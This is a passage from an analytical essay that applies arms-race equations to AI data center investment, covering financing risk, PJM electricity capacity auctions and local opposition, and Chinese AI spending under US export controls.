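In the earlier example of Caspary's model, C₀ was 100, upkeep M was 1 and each unit earned r = 0.9 toward its own upkeep, so the build-up could reach 1,000 units. Suppose lenders supply 60 of the 100, and the side has reached 600 units and is adding 40 a year. If the lenders stop, the 40 from other sources no longer covers the upkeep shortfall of 60, and the side starts shrinking by 20 units a year toward a new limit of 400. If the units covered all of their own upkeep (r = 1), the side would still add 40 units a year after losing the same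 lenders, down from 100.

Weak borrowers are therefore at a double disadvantage, because they need outside money just to keep what they have and lenders refuse them first. CoreWeave's yield passed 16 percent while Alphabet and Amazon carried on with plans several times as large. For this reason, *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* (Phillips and Peck, 2026) describes CoreWeave as a kind of early warning for the wider AI trade. According to EconoTimes, the Bank of England also found that lenders were demanding more from lower-rated AI borrowers, while the effect on wider markets stayed limited.

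Trouble at weak firms can spread to strong ones. When a developer goes bankrupt, it stops paying its cloud company, which loses revenue and also writes down its shares in the developer. On October 15, while CoreWeave's bonds were falling in price, South Korea's main share index fell 7.57 percent as investors sold the memory chip makers Samsung and SK Hynix. Gibson attributes those losses to doubts about AI investment and to persistent American inflation.

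Such a limit is as hard to predict from past spending as Gorbachev's cuts were from Soviet budgets. A regression on the years before lenders withdraw would correctly estimate α as close to zero for those years, but that estimate would not help predict spending once they withdraw.

### Would a crash slow AI down?

A crash would reduce new investment much more than existing computing power. Suppose that companies' server purchases grew by 70 percent a year, Epoch AI's trend, and then stopped completely, and that every server lasts six years. Only about a sixth of the stock would wear out in the first three years, because most of it would be new. Researchers could keep improving their models on the remaining servers. Progress would slow, since recent gains have depended partly on ever larger training runs, but capability would not fall as it would if a country scrapped its battleships. If investment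 only halved, as it did in telecom, the total stock would probably keep growing for some time.

The existing chips would also change hands. If a cloud company bought a bankrupt rival's data centers for a third of their original cost, the machines would have to earn only a third as much to repay their new owner. In the equations, the crash writes off the debt and removes the interest term di for the buyer, so the net burden falls. With fewer competitors and cheaper capacity, the surviving companies can then be better able to finance themselves than before the crash.

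Developers whose revenue covers little of their costs would be more vulnerable to a loss of investment. At its present revenue, OpenAI would have to cut more than half of its spending or find a buyer if investors stopped supporting it. A sale would move its models and staff to a richer company. The remaining rivals could each spend more, so a race with fewer participants would not necessarily be slower.

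A government may also decide who the buyer is. Hutchison Whampoa, a Hong Kong company, joined the bid for Global Crossing but withdrew in 2003 after American officials raised security concerns about foreign control of the network. Officials would probably examine the sale of a frontier AI developer at least as closely. If they ruled out foreign buyers and no American company could afford the developer, the government might pay to keep it running.

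## Electricity supply and local opposition to data centers

Lack of money had not stopped the largest data center builders by December 2026, but a company with plenty of cash can still wait years for electricity. Data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, or 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, up from about 270 terawatt-hours in 2020, according to International Energy Agency figures reproduced by Our World in Data. In the United States the share was 5 percent, and AI-focused data centers probably accounted for about 2 percent. AI's part is growing fastest. Ostrovsky (2026) reports in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, an overview for Epoch AI, that the power needed to train a frontier model has roughly doubled every year. On that trend, AI data centers in the US could need 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade. One gigawatt of continuous power would supply more than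 800,000 American homes.

Electricity could restrain the build-up by arriving too slowly, costing too much, or making data centers so unpopular that communities refuse them. Of these, delays have mattered most to the companies so far, and price has mattered least. Much of the cost has fallen on households that earn nothing from AI, and their resistance is the closest thing in the build-up to fatigue in the ordinary sense.

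### How a data center gets power

The strain is greatest on a few regional grids. PJM Interconnection runs the high-voltage grid for 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C. Its area includes northern Virginia, which has the largest cluster of data centers in the world.

A developer there first asks the local utility for a connection. The utility studies whether its lines and substations can carry the load, and builds new ones if they can't. The region also needs enough power plants to meet demand on the hottest and coldest days. PJM arranges this through capacity auctions. It forecasts peak demand, normally three years ahead, and pays plant owners to be available. Utilities pay for the capacity and pass the cost on to their customers.

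Either step can take years. In 2024 Dominion Energy, the main utility in northern Virginia, warned that the largest new data centers might wait up to seven years for a connection. New power plants must also apply to join the grid, and PJM stopped taking ordinary applications in 2022 while it cleared a backlog. Many of the plants it then approved were still not built because they lacked financing, permits or equipment.

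In its January load forecast, PJM (2026) expected peak summer demand to rise from about 156 gigawatts in 2026 to 222 gigawatts in 2036, mostly because of data centers. The grid's record peak dates from 2006, so this would be a sharp change. But nobody knows how many of the planned data centers will be built. Developers often ask several utilities for power for the same project, and PJM's executives have warned that the resulting forecasts are irrationally high, according to Energy Connects' *Key US Power Grid Cuts Demand Outlook on Overstated AI Boom*. PJM now counts near-term projects only if they have firm commitments, which is partly why it cut its forecast for 2028 by 4.4 gigawatts.

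### Capacity prices rose elevenfold

The table shows the price in each of PJM's last five main auctions, as listed in the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). A delivery year runs from June to May.

| Delivery year | Price per megawatt-day | Shortfall against PJM's reliability requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | none |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | none |
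| 2026/27 | $329.17 | none |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | 6,517 MW |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | 6,831 MW |

The last three prices are at a cap that PJM agreed on with state governors. PJM's independent market monitor estimated that the 2027/28 auction would have cost $9.9 billion more without the cap, Utility Dive reported.

A shortfall does not make blackouts certain, because PJM (2026) still expects to have 14.7 percent more capacity than peak demand in 2028/29. The shortfall is measured against the larger margin PJM needs to meet its standard of one outage from lack of supply in ten years.

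The July 2026 auction brought in only 525 megawatts of new or expanded generation, even though high prices should attract new power plants, while the forecast peak rose by about 2,000 megawatts. Most of the other additional capacity came from existing plants that PJM now rates as more reliable, or that had not taken part in the previous auction. New Jersey's investigators found that investors were delaying because they could not tell how much data center demand would appear, or how PJM would change its market. The cap presumably also reduced the incentive to build. For comparison, at Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, the four largest cloud companies' capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 would pay for about 5 gigawatts of data centers, though they build worldwide and also spend on other things.

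PJM planned to fill the gap with a special "backstop" purchase of about 6.8 gigawatts in September. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees regional grids, approved only part of the plan because of concerns about who would pay (Howland, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*, 2026). PJM filed a new version in October and now intends to open bidding on March 1, 2027 (Marcellus Drilling News, *PJM Fixes Data Center Power Auction, Aims for March 2027 Restart*, 2026).

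By November most of the projected shortage had disappeared. Utilities had lowered their demand forecasts for large customers, and analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought the planned purchase might shrink to 630 megawatts, according to Howland's *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (2026). If they are right, more than nine-tenths of the planned purchase was for demand that utilities no longer expect in the period it was meant to cover. Demand may still grow in the long term. In August PJM said that data center demand could increase by 70 gigawatts by 2038 (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*).

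### Turbines and transformers

Even an investor who trusts the forecasts has to wait for equipment. Three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, make most of the world's large gas turbines. By the end of 2025 GE Vernova had orders and reservations for about 80 gigawatts, roughly four years of output at the rate it planned to reach in 2026. Manufacturers have expanded cautiously, partly because a boom in American gas plants collapsed in the early 2000s and left them with idle factories. Large transformers, which change the voltage between power lines and their users, took two to three years to arrive in 2025, up from about one year before the pandemic. PJM blamed its first shortfall partly on such "global supply chain friction".

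Some projects have stood idle as a result. Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that two new data centers in Santa Clara, California, could remain empty for years because the city's utility had too little power for them. That month Amazon complained to Oregon's regulators that a utility had failed to supply power to four Amazon sites. Microsoft's late deliveries of computing capacity in 2026 also show that money does not always prevent delays, although the company did not attribute them specifically to power.

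### Power costs much less than chips

Epoch AI models a typical American data center with 1 gigawatt of computing equipment. Owning and running it costs about $8.5 billion a year, with the price of the buildings and servers spread over their lifetimes. The model assumes that electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, that the equipment runs at 71 percent of its maximum on average, and that cooling and other overheads add 14 percent. These inputs imply an electricity bill of about $590 million a year, or 7 percent of the total cost. Servers account for 60 percent of the total, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so they cost between eight and nine times as much as electricity.

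Electricity for newer chips may cost more per kilowatt-hour. Foxconn, which assembles servers, estimates that a 1-gigawatt site with NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips costs $47 billion to build and uses $1.3 billion of electricity a year (Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*). That would be about 15 cents per kilowatt-hour if the site drew a full gigawatt all year. But Foxconn puts hardware depreciation at six times the power bill, so electricity would still cost much less than the hardware.

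Even the jump in PJM's capacity prices hardly changes these totals. A site that draws 1.14 gigawatts at its peak would pay about $135 million a year for capacity at $325 per megawatt-day, compared with $12 million at the 2024/25 price. The difference is about 1.4 percent of the site's annual cost. Replacing servers sooner would add far more. Epoch AI calculates that the site would cost $13 billion a year if its servers lasted only three years.

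Waiting for power is much more expensive than paying extra for it, so a company in a hurry would accept a very high price to avoid the queue. At the earlier, generous estimate of 28 cents of cash a year per dollar of capital spending, a finished $38 billion site that sat without power for a year would forgo about $10.6 billion, or 18 times its annual electricity bill.

### Ways around the grid

Many companies generate electricity by burning natural gas on site. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, brought a 140-megawatt data center online this way in 122 days, according to Ostrovsky. Developers were paying roughly $2,000 to $2,500 per kilowatt for new gas plants in 2025, so powering the 1-gigawatt example would add $2.3 to $2.9 billion, or 6 to 8 percent, to the upfront cost. Spare turbines for breakdowns would add more, and the company would pay for fuel instead of electricity from the utility.

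Generating power from gas on site lets a data center avoid waiting for a grid connection, but it lengthens the backlog of turbine orders. It can also expose neighbors to pollution. A University of Tennessee analysis for TIME found that nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory diseases, spiked near xAI's data center in Memphis after the company installed its turbines.

Batteries run down after a few hours, so they can cover a short peak but cannot power a data center for days. Using less power when the grid is busiest is more promising. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the US grid could accommodate 76 gigawatts of new demand if data centers cut their yearly consumption by 0.25 percent at the right times, the equivalent of shutting down completely for 22 hours a year. If we value the lost computing at what the 1-gigawatt site costs to own and run, the loss is only about $21 million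 a year. The technical side is harder, and Ostrovsky remarks that data centers would already be doing this if it were easy. A training run needs a steady supply, and an interruption can affect thousands of chips at once.

The rules for supplying large new customers are also unsettled. In January, PJM (2026) offered these customers a choice between bringing their own new generation and accepting supply cuts before an emergency. FERC rejected most of the resulting plan in October because it intruded on the states' powers and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

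Companies can also build elsewhere. Texas has attracted many of them, including OpenAI, whose large site in Abilene has its own gas plant. Texas has no capacity auction like PJM's and mainly pays generators for the electricity they deliver. A 2025 state law lets the grid operator cut power to large new data centers in an emergency. Abroad, OpenAI and its partners announced a 1-gigawatt data center in Abu Dhabi in 2025, though sites there need American permission to import the best chips. A frontier training run could need 10 gigawatts by 2030, while the largest American power plant has a capacity of about 7, but Ostrovsky expects that companies could split the work among distant data centers connected by fiber-optic cable.

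These workarounds probably explain why the cloud companies' total spending kept growing rapidly despite the shortage of grid power and the queues for it.

### Who pays through electricity bills

Joseph Bowring, president of the firm that acts as PJM's market monitor, attributes $6.3 billion, or 38 percent, of the $16.4 billion in charges from the July auction to data centers. Over the last four auctions, the share is 46 percent, or $29.4 billion (Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026)). These charges include the effect of data centers that do not exist yet. ITIF's *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026) explains that under rules that count planned data centers, a forecast alone can raise household costs.

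If households pay in proportion to their 37 percent share of PJM's electricity use, their part of the $29.4 billion comes to about $40 per resident a year over four years. The actual amount varies widely, because some utilities own power plants or have long contracts that shield their customers from auction prices. PJM expected the price it set in July 2025 to raise some customers' bills by 1.5 to 5 percent.

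Capacity is only one component of wholesale electricity costs. In PJM's area, those costs rose from $43.5 billion to $67 billion in 2025. The monitor's figures, as Utility Dive reported them, imply that capacity accounted for about a third of the increase. Electricity itself accounted for more than half. Wholesale costs rose 46 percent in the first part of 2026, to $56.7 billion, and data center load made up 9 percent of that total (Howland, 2026, *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs*).

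Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, mainly blame PJM for the increase in household bills, which they put at about 20 percent. They rebuilt PJM's reliability model and estimate that errors in it cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells energy data to the industry, so it has some interest in defending data centers. But their claim and Bowring's can both be correct, because Bowring estimates what the same auctions would have cost without data centers, while SemiAnalysis estimates what better auctions would have cost with them. If high demand and bad rules reinforce each other, removing either would save much of the same money.

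Outside PJM, the evidence that data centers raise bills is weaker. Ostrovsky cites a 2025 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study that found that states with faster demand growth tended to have lower average retail prices. When a grid has spare capacity, more customers can share its fixed costs. Virginia's prices often rose by less than the national average between 2020 and 2025, even with its data centers. Texas has also had strong data center demand, and its recent price increase was in line with the national average. The effect on bills seems to depend on how much spare capacity a grid has and how its rules divide the cost of new equipment.

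### Moratoria and elections

Residents also object to noise, water use, pollution and the loss of farmland, so lower bills would not satisfy everyone. Data centers bring some local benefits, especially property tax revenue and construction work, but most states exempt their equipment from sales tax.

In northern Virginia, Loudoun County stopped approving data centers automatically in March 2025 and now requires a public review of each one. A judge in neighboring Prince William County voided the rezoning for a proposed complex of 37 data centers that August, and the developers appealed. Counties in Georgia and Indiana adopted temporary bans to give themselves time to write rules. By July 2026, the rating agency Morningstar DBRS was warning that some major projects had been canceled and that states were considering taxes, restrictions and temporary bans of their own. It said that such opposition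 could weaken the credit of data center projects, which would raise the builders' interest rates.

A local refusal often moves a data center without preventing it. Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large project in August 2025. The developer continued with a redesigned version on the same land, which lay outside the city limits.

Ireland's restrictions were harder to avoid because they covered the whole Dublin area, where most of the country's data centers are. The national grid operator effectively stopped offering them new connections there in 2021, which slowed growth for several years. By 2024 data centers used 22 percent of Ireland's electricity, more than four times the American share. In December 2025 regulators allowed new connections again, on condition that each large data center provides generation or storage to match its demand, which adds to its cost.

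American politicians have mostly gone straight to asking the companies to pay. In November 2025 Democrats won two seats on Georgia's utility commission after campaigning on rising bills, and New Jersey elected a governor, Mikie Sherrill, who had promised to freeze electricity rates. The cost of power remained a major issue in PJM's states as the 2026 elections approached. Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, who was running for re-election, had negotiated the cap on PJM's prices. The monitor estimates that the cap saved $13.1 billion in its first two auctions.

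In March 2026 Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price increases caused by their data centers. Bowring thinks this is impossible under PJM's current rules, because data centers and households buy capacity in the same auction. He wants data centers to contract for their own power plants or buy capacity in a separate auction. In October the Department of Energy urged PJM to make large new users pay for the supply they need (*Energy Department Supports FERC’s Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers*, 2026). In November the monitor and state consumer advocates asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it had removed data centers from the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

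### Three limits in the equations

The supply of turbines, transformers and grid connections limits how much data center capacity companies can build in a year. In symbols, dx/dt ≤ R, where x is the capacity built so far and R is the most that suppliers can support in a year. This limit turns exponential growth into linear growth but does not stop it, and R rises as manufacturers expand. Capability can also grow without more electricity. If new chips do 30 percent more computing per watt each year, a site that replaces all its servers after six years gets nearly five times as much computing from the same grid connection.

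The cost of electricity rises with the stock of data centers, so it has the same form as −αx. But the companies' share of this cost is small. In Epoch AI's model, the power bill is about 1.6 cents a year for each dollar of upfront cost. The return of 28 cents is already net of that bill, so only a higher electricity price would reduce it. Doubling the price would lower the return to about 26 cents.

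Local opposition can block new data centers but leaves existing ones running. Suppose communities refuse a share px of proposed projects, where x is the stock already built and p is a constant. Growth is then multiplied by 1 − px and stops when x reaches 1/p, whatever the rival does. The fatigue term in arms race models can also make an existing stock shrink.

The table applies each limit to the symmetric example with a return of 0.3, in which growth never levels off. It uses a building cap of 20 units a year, an increase of 0.016 in α, and refusals with p = 0.002.

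| Limit | After 20 years | After 40 years | Resting level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 639 | about 5,360 | none |
| Cap on building | 361 | 761 | none |
| Electricity price doubles | 520 | about 3,310 | none |
| Refusals rise with the stock | 313 | 476 | 500 |

The building cap and the refusals have similar effects after twenty years, so they are easy to confuse. But suppliers with a long backlog of orders have a reason to expand, while each new data center may make the next one harder to approve.

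The higher electricity price has the same form as Richardson's fatigue term, but its effect is weak. Local refusal to accept data centers is closer to what he meant by fatigue, because people are acting on a burden they already feel. In the notation α = wb, b is the cost and w is the weight the company gives it. Households bear much of that cost, and a moratorium forces the company to give it some weight.

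The companies could probably overcome part of this resistance with money. The monitor's $29.4 billion comes to about $7.4 billion a year, roughly 1 percent of what the four largest cloud companies planned to spend on capital projects in 2026. Data center owners could easily afford to pay all of it, which would remove one of the main objections to building more. Noise, pollution and the loss of farmland would be harder to compensate for, and a county can still refuse a data center that covers the costs it imposes.

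## China's AI spending and the role of state money

Chinese companies can get electricity more easily than American ones, but they cannot buy enough advanced chips. They also earn less from their models, and governments pay for more of the build-up. Richardson's model allows for these differences, because α and β need not be equal and the stability of the race depends on both.

### Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance

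In the third quarter of 2026, the online retailer Alibaba raised its capital spending by 60 percent, to 50.5 billion yuan ($7.5 billion), and Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, raised its by 527 percent, to 81.4 billion yuan ($12.2 billion), according to *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026). Tencent's increase is so large partly because it spent less than planned in 2025, when it could not get enough chips.

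The table gives cash figures in billions of yuan. The coverage ratio is operating cash flow divided by cash spent on investment.

| Company | Operating cash flow | Investment | Free cash flow | Coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 15.7 | 50.5 | −34.5 | 0.31 |
| Tencent, as reported | 2.6 | 65.1 | −69.1 | 0.04 |
| Tencent, with computing prepayments counted as investment | 88.6 | 151.1 | −69.1 | 0.59 |

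Tencent's reported ratio is misleading because the company subtracts advance payments for computing from operating cash flow, even though they pay for future computing much as capex does. TMTPost's *腾讯控股：第三季度录得负自由现金流691亿元，资本开支付款651亿元* (2026) reports that third-quarter free cash flow was minus 69.1 billion yuan and would have been plus 16.9 billion without the advance payments, so they must have come to 86 billion yuan.

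When the prepayments are counted as investment, Alibaba and Tencent together covered 52% of their roughly $30 billion in spending, while the four largest American cloud companies covered 87% of their roughly $202 billion.

AI accounts for only part of the Chinese shortfall. Alibaba is also losing money on rapid deliveries in a price war for shoppers, although those losses shrank during the quarter. It can afford several years of deficits. It held 474.5 billion yuan in cash and liquid investments at the end of June, before subtracting debt, and sold HK$80 billion of new shares in August. *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026) reports that Alibaba expects its investment to peak in 2027 and early 2028 and its cash flow to turn positive again in the second half of 2028.

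ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is private and publishes no cash flow statement. The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending* relies on three unnamed people for its figures. ITHome's *因AI投入加大，消息称字节跳动今年上半年利润降至200亿美元* (2026) reports that revenue was $120 billion in the first half of 2026 and that the company recently borrowed about $30 billion from banks, its largest loan ever. ifeng's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026) reports that ByteDance's net margin fell from 26 percent in 2023 to 16.7 percent.

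The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that ByteDance planned to spend 160 billion yuan in 2026. By May the company had raised its plan by at least 25 percent (Feng, 2026, *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*). If the increase started from that figure, ByteDance now planned to spend at least 200 billion yuan, or about $30 billion, which its profit alone would cover. The size of the loan suggests that spending has grown further, or that ByteDance wants a reserve.

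Some of the extra spending goes to higher prices rather than more computing. Feng points to rising memory costs at ByteDance, and Alibaba cites more expensive chip components as one reason for its increase. If equipment prices rose by 30 percent, for example, a 60 percent increase in capital spending would buy only 23 percent more equipment.

### What Chinese models earn

Alibaba reports separate results for the unit that develops its Qwen models and apps. In the third quarter, this unit had revenue of 4.4 billion yuan and an adjusted loss of 10.5 billion yuan, so revenue covered 30% of its costs, down from 46% a year earlier. The cost of answering users' requests grew with the number of requests.

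Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, says that investment in AI computing pays for itself within three years. That would be a return of at least 33 percent a year, above even the generous estimate of 28 percent for the American cloud companies. Revenue at Alibaba's cloud business, which rents out computers, rose 53 percent, and its adjusted profit rose 121 percent to 8.8 billion yuan. But the unit that develops Alibaba's models is still losing money, and the two together lost 1.7 billion yuan, compared with a profit of 0.6 billion a year before.

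Smaller developers cover even less of their costs with revenue. Zhipu and MiniMax published accounts when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Zhipu had revenue of 191 million yuan and an adjusted loss of 1.75 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, a coverage ratio of about 0.10. MiniMax had revenue of $53 million and an adjusted loss of $186 million in the first nine months of 2025, a ratio of 0.22. Their revenue has grown since, but they still depend on investors. By September 2026, Zhipu was raising $5 billion in shares and convertible bonds, over a hundred times its 2024 revenue.

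Low prices explain part of the gap. In May 2024 the developer DeepSeek offered a model for 1 yuan per million input tokens, and within weeks Alibaba cut the price of one of its models by 97 percent. After such a cut, customers have to use 33 times as many tokens for revenue to stay the same.

Many Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, so anyone with suitable chips can run the models without paying the developer. Alibaba loses less from this than Zhipu does because some people who download Qwen rent Alibaba's servers to run it. Alibaba also has not released the weights of its strongest "Max" models. For a developer without a cloud business, publishing weights attracts users and builds reputation but earns little money, which makes ρ small.

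Free model weights probably lower ρ in the United States too. A company that can run a good Chinese model for the cost of the servers will pay an American developer only for the difference in quality. In Richardson's equations, this competition strengthens the brake on both sides.

### Announced money and spent money

Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance pay for their data centers mainly from their own earnings and outside finance. State money matters more to chip makers, small developers and the data centers that local governments sponsor. Most of the well-known spending figures are targets or commitments.

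| Program | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Third national chip fund, 2024 | 344 billion yuan | registered capital, which the owners pay in over several years |
| National AI fund, 2025 | 60 billion yuan | committed capital |
| National venture capital guidance fund, 2025 | 1 trillion yuan | target over 20 years, including private and local money |
| Bank of China program for AI companies, 2025 | 1 trillion yuan | planned financing over five years, much of it loans |
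| Shanghai vouchers, 2025 | 1 billion yuan | announced, including 600 million for computing |
| Shenzhen training vouchers | 500 million yuan a year | upper limit |

The rows overlap because the chip fund is an investor in the AI fund, so adding them up would count some money twice. Actual spending can also fall far short of what was announced. Wuhan's Hongxin chip factory had a planned budget of 128 billion yuan, but its backers had invested only about 15 billion by the end of 2019, and the project collapsed without producing chips commercially.

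Bank of America estimated in June 2025 that China would invest 600 to 700 billion yuan in AI that year, with up to 400 billion ($56 billion) coming from the government. Nobody has published accounts to check this forecast against. Some spending is better documented, such as the roughly 1.8 billion yuan that state-backed investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put into Zhipu in March 2025, which was more than nine times the company's revenue for the first half of 2025.

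With a computing voucher, a city pays part of a developer's bill for rented computing. The data center gains a customer, and the voucher appears as revenue in its accounts even though the money is public. Similarly, a cloud company's investment in a developer can come back to the company as sales.

State money can also fund computing capacity that nobody uses. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025 that, by Chinese press estimates, up to 80 percent of China's new computing capacity was idle. Many local governments had rushed into data centers without the chips or staff that customers wanted. An idle center earns nothing to offset its cost, so it carries the full burden α, as a battleship does, but adds nothing to military strength. Many of these governments are deep in debt, so they may tire of paying sooner than Beijing does.

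### Plenty of power, too few chips

China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and it added over 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024. Much of the new capacity is solar and wind, which on average produce well below their rated capacity, but connecting a data center to the grid is rarely the main obstacle to building one. In late 2025 the Financial Times reported that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting power bills by up to half for large data centers that used Chinese chips.

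Cheap power partly makes up for less efficient chips. SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that a large system built by Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, used 2.3 times as much electricity per unit of computing as NVIDIA's best system of the time. Electricity is about 7 percent of the yearly cost of Epoch AI's typical American data center. Using 2.3 times as much would raise that to 16 percent of the original total, and paying half price would lower it to 8 percent. A company could therefore afford the extra electricity, but cheap power does not help if it cannot get chips.

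The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, and Chinese companies responded partly by renting computing abroad. In November, the US Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls announced a rule restricting this (BIS, 2026). Exporters now need a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Most sales of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also require a license.

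The rule seems to affect training models more than running them. Tencent's strategy chief, James Mitchell, said the company's cloud business mostly runs finished models, which it can do on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. But its president, Martin Lau, admitted training the next model would take longer and said the rule "sets everyone back in China". Tencent may therefore keep much of its AI income while its models improve more slowly.

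Alibaba also expects its sales to suffer. Wu said cloud revenue might grow by 30 to 45 percent in 2027, before growth recovers to 50 percent or more by 2028. He also said Alibaba might lower its target of more than 20 gigawatts of data centers by 2032, and its capex with it, according to TMTPost's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调*. If Alibaba does cut them, a major builder will have scaled back because of a foreign government's rule while it still had money to spend.

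In the equations, the chip shortage limits how fast x can grow, like the American shortage of turbines and grid connections. But the United States imposes the chip limit on its rival deliberately, as Admiral Fisher did when he made battleships more expensive for Germany. The shortage may not last. Alibaba expects most of its new AI computing after 2027 to use chips from its own subsidiary, T-Head, and Lau thinks the American rules will speed up China's chip industry. Both companies have reasons to reassure investors, and Alibaba also plans to list T-Head on the stock market.

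### What the American government pays

The American build-up relies mostly on private money, but some public money is involved. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The full $800 million would equal about nine hours of the four largest cloud companies' capex in the third quarter of 2026. The Pentagon also gets a service in return, so the contracts are closer to ordinary revenue than to a subsidy.

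Tax treatment is worth more. A July 2025 law lets companies deduct the full price of equipment from their taxable income in the first year. Under the ordinary schedule, they would deduct 20 percent that year and the rest over the next five. At a tax rate of 21 percent, a company that buys $100 billion of servers pays $16.8 billion less tax in the first year and $16.8 billion more over the next five. At an interest rate of 7 percent, the delay is worth about $2.3 billion.

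The deduction works like an interest-free loan, and a company that buys more equipment every year keeps renewing that loan. Alphabet benefits immediately because it has profits to tax. A company that makes losses has to wait for the benefit, so the rule favors builders that already have a profitable business.

States also give up tax revenue. In Virginia, exempting data center equipment from sales tax cost about $928 million in fiscal 2023, according to the state legislature's auditors. Congress provided $39 billion in incentives for chip factories in 2022, and in August 2025 the federal government took about a tenth of Intel in return for $8.9 billion, mostly grants it had promised but not yet paid. The Department of Energy also lent $1 billion toward restarting a Three Mile Island reactor whose power Microsoft has agreed to buy. If the borrower repays, the loan's only public cost is the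 favorable interest rate, though the government will also have borne the risk of default.

The American build-up therefore does cost the state money, but these sums are small next to what the companies spend. China's total spending is probably much smaller, with the state paying a much larger share of it.

### What unequal burdens do to the race

α is China's net burden and β is the United States', with k = l = 0.3 and α = 0.5. The race is damped only if αβ exceeds kl, so β must exceed 0.09 / 0.5 = 0.18. With grievances of 10 on both sides, the resting levels change as follows.

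| American net burden β | China's resting level | American resting level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 133 |
| 0.2 | 500 | 800 |
| 0.18 or less | none | none |

China's level rises even though its own brake doesn't change, as in the earlier example where only one side earned revenue. Just below the threshold, the race is weakly unstable. Both sides eventually grow by about 2 percent a year if β is 0.15, and by about 14 percent a year if β is zero.

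These values are illustrative. The coverage ratios cannot replace them, because fast growth lowers coverage regardless of the eventual return. But the ratios suggest that Chinese companies carry the heavier burden before state support.

A subsidy lowers the burden on the company that decides how much to build, though the country as a whole still pays. This affects stability in the same way as revenue. Moderate subsidies on both sides can remove the brake even when a larger subsidy on one side would not. If both burdens start at 0.5, the race stays damped until subsidies cover 64 percent of the cost on one side alone, or 40 percent on both.

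Export controls work in the other direction. If they raise China's α to 0.75, the race is damped as long as β exceeds 0.12. But this assumes that k, China's reaction to American capability, stays at 0.3. If the controls also convince Beijing that it must catch up, and k rises to 0.45, the threshold returns to 0.18 and the race is no more stable than it was without the controls.

### Companies that pay and governments that compete

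In Richardson's model, each country pays for its own arms and fears the other country. In AI, companies pay for most of the spending while governments worry about the foreign rival, and their interests can conflict. NVIDIA would earn more if it could sell freely to China, but the US government limits its sales. ByteDance is spending a larger share of its budget on Chinese chips, which Feng attributes partly to the Chinese government's wishes. Both governments are willing to reduce their own companies' profits for national security.

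A company's closest competitor is often in the same country. Alibaba competes with ByteDance and Tencent for Chinese customers, and Anthropic with OpenAI for American ones. Suppose each country has two equal companies, and each company responds to its domestic rival with coefficient d and to each foreign company with coefficient f. Adding up the two companies in one country gives

dX/dt = 2fY − (α − d)X + G

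where X and Y are the national totals and G is the sum of the two companies' grievance terms. Domestic competition reduces the country's apparent fatigue from α to α − d, just as revenue does. With α = 0.5 and d = 0.3, an analyst who looked only at national totals would find a fatigue coefficient of 0.2 and might conclude that the build-up was paying for itself, even if no company earned anything.

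With f = 0.05 and G = 20, each country settles at 200 units. If a treaty between the governments removed all reaction to foreign companies, each would settle at 100. If domestic rivalry disappeared too, the level would be 40. A third equal company in each country would lower the national fatigue coefficient to α − 2d, or −0.1, so both countries would keep building even with the treaty. To stop that growth, each government would have to restrain competition among its own companies.
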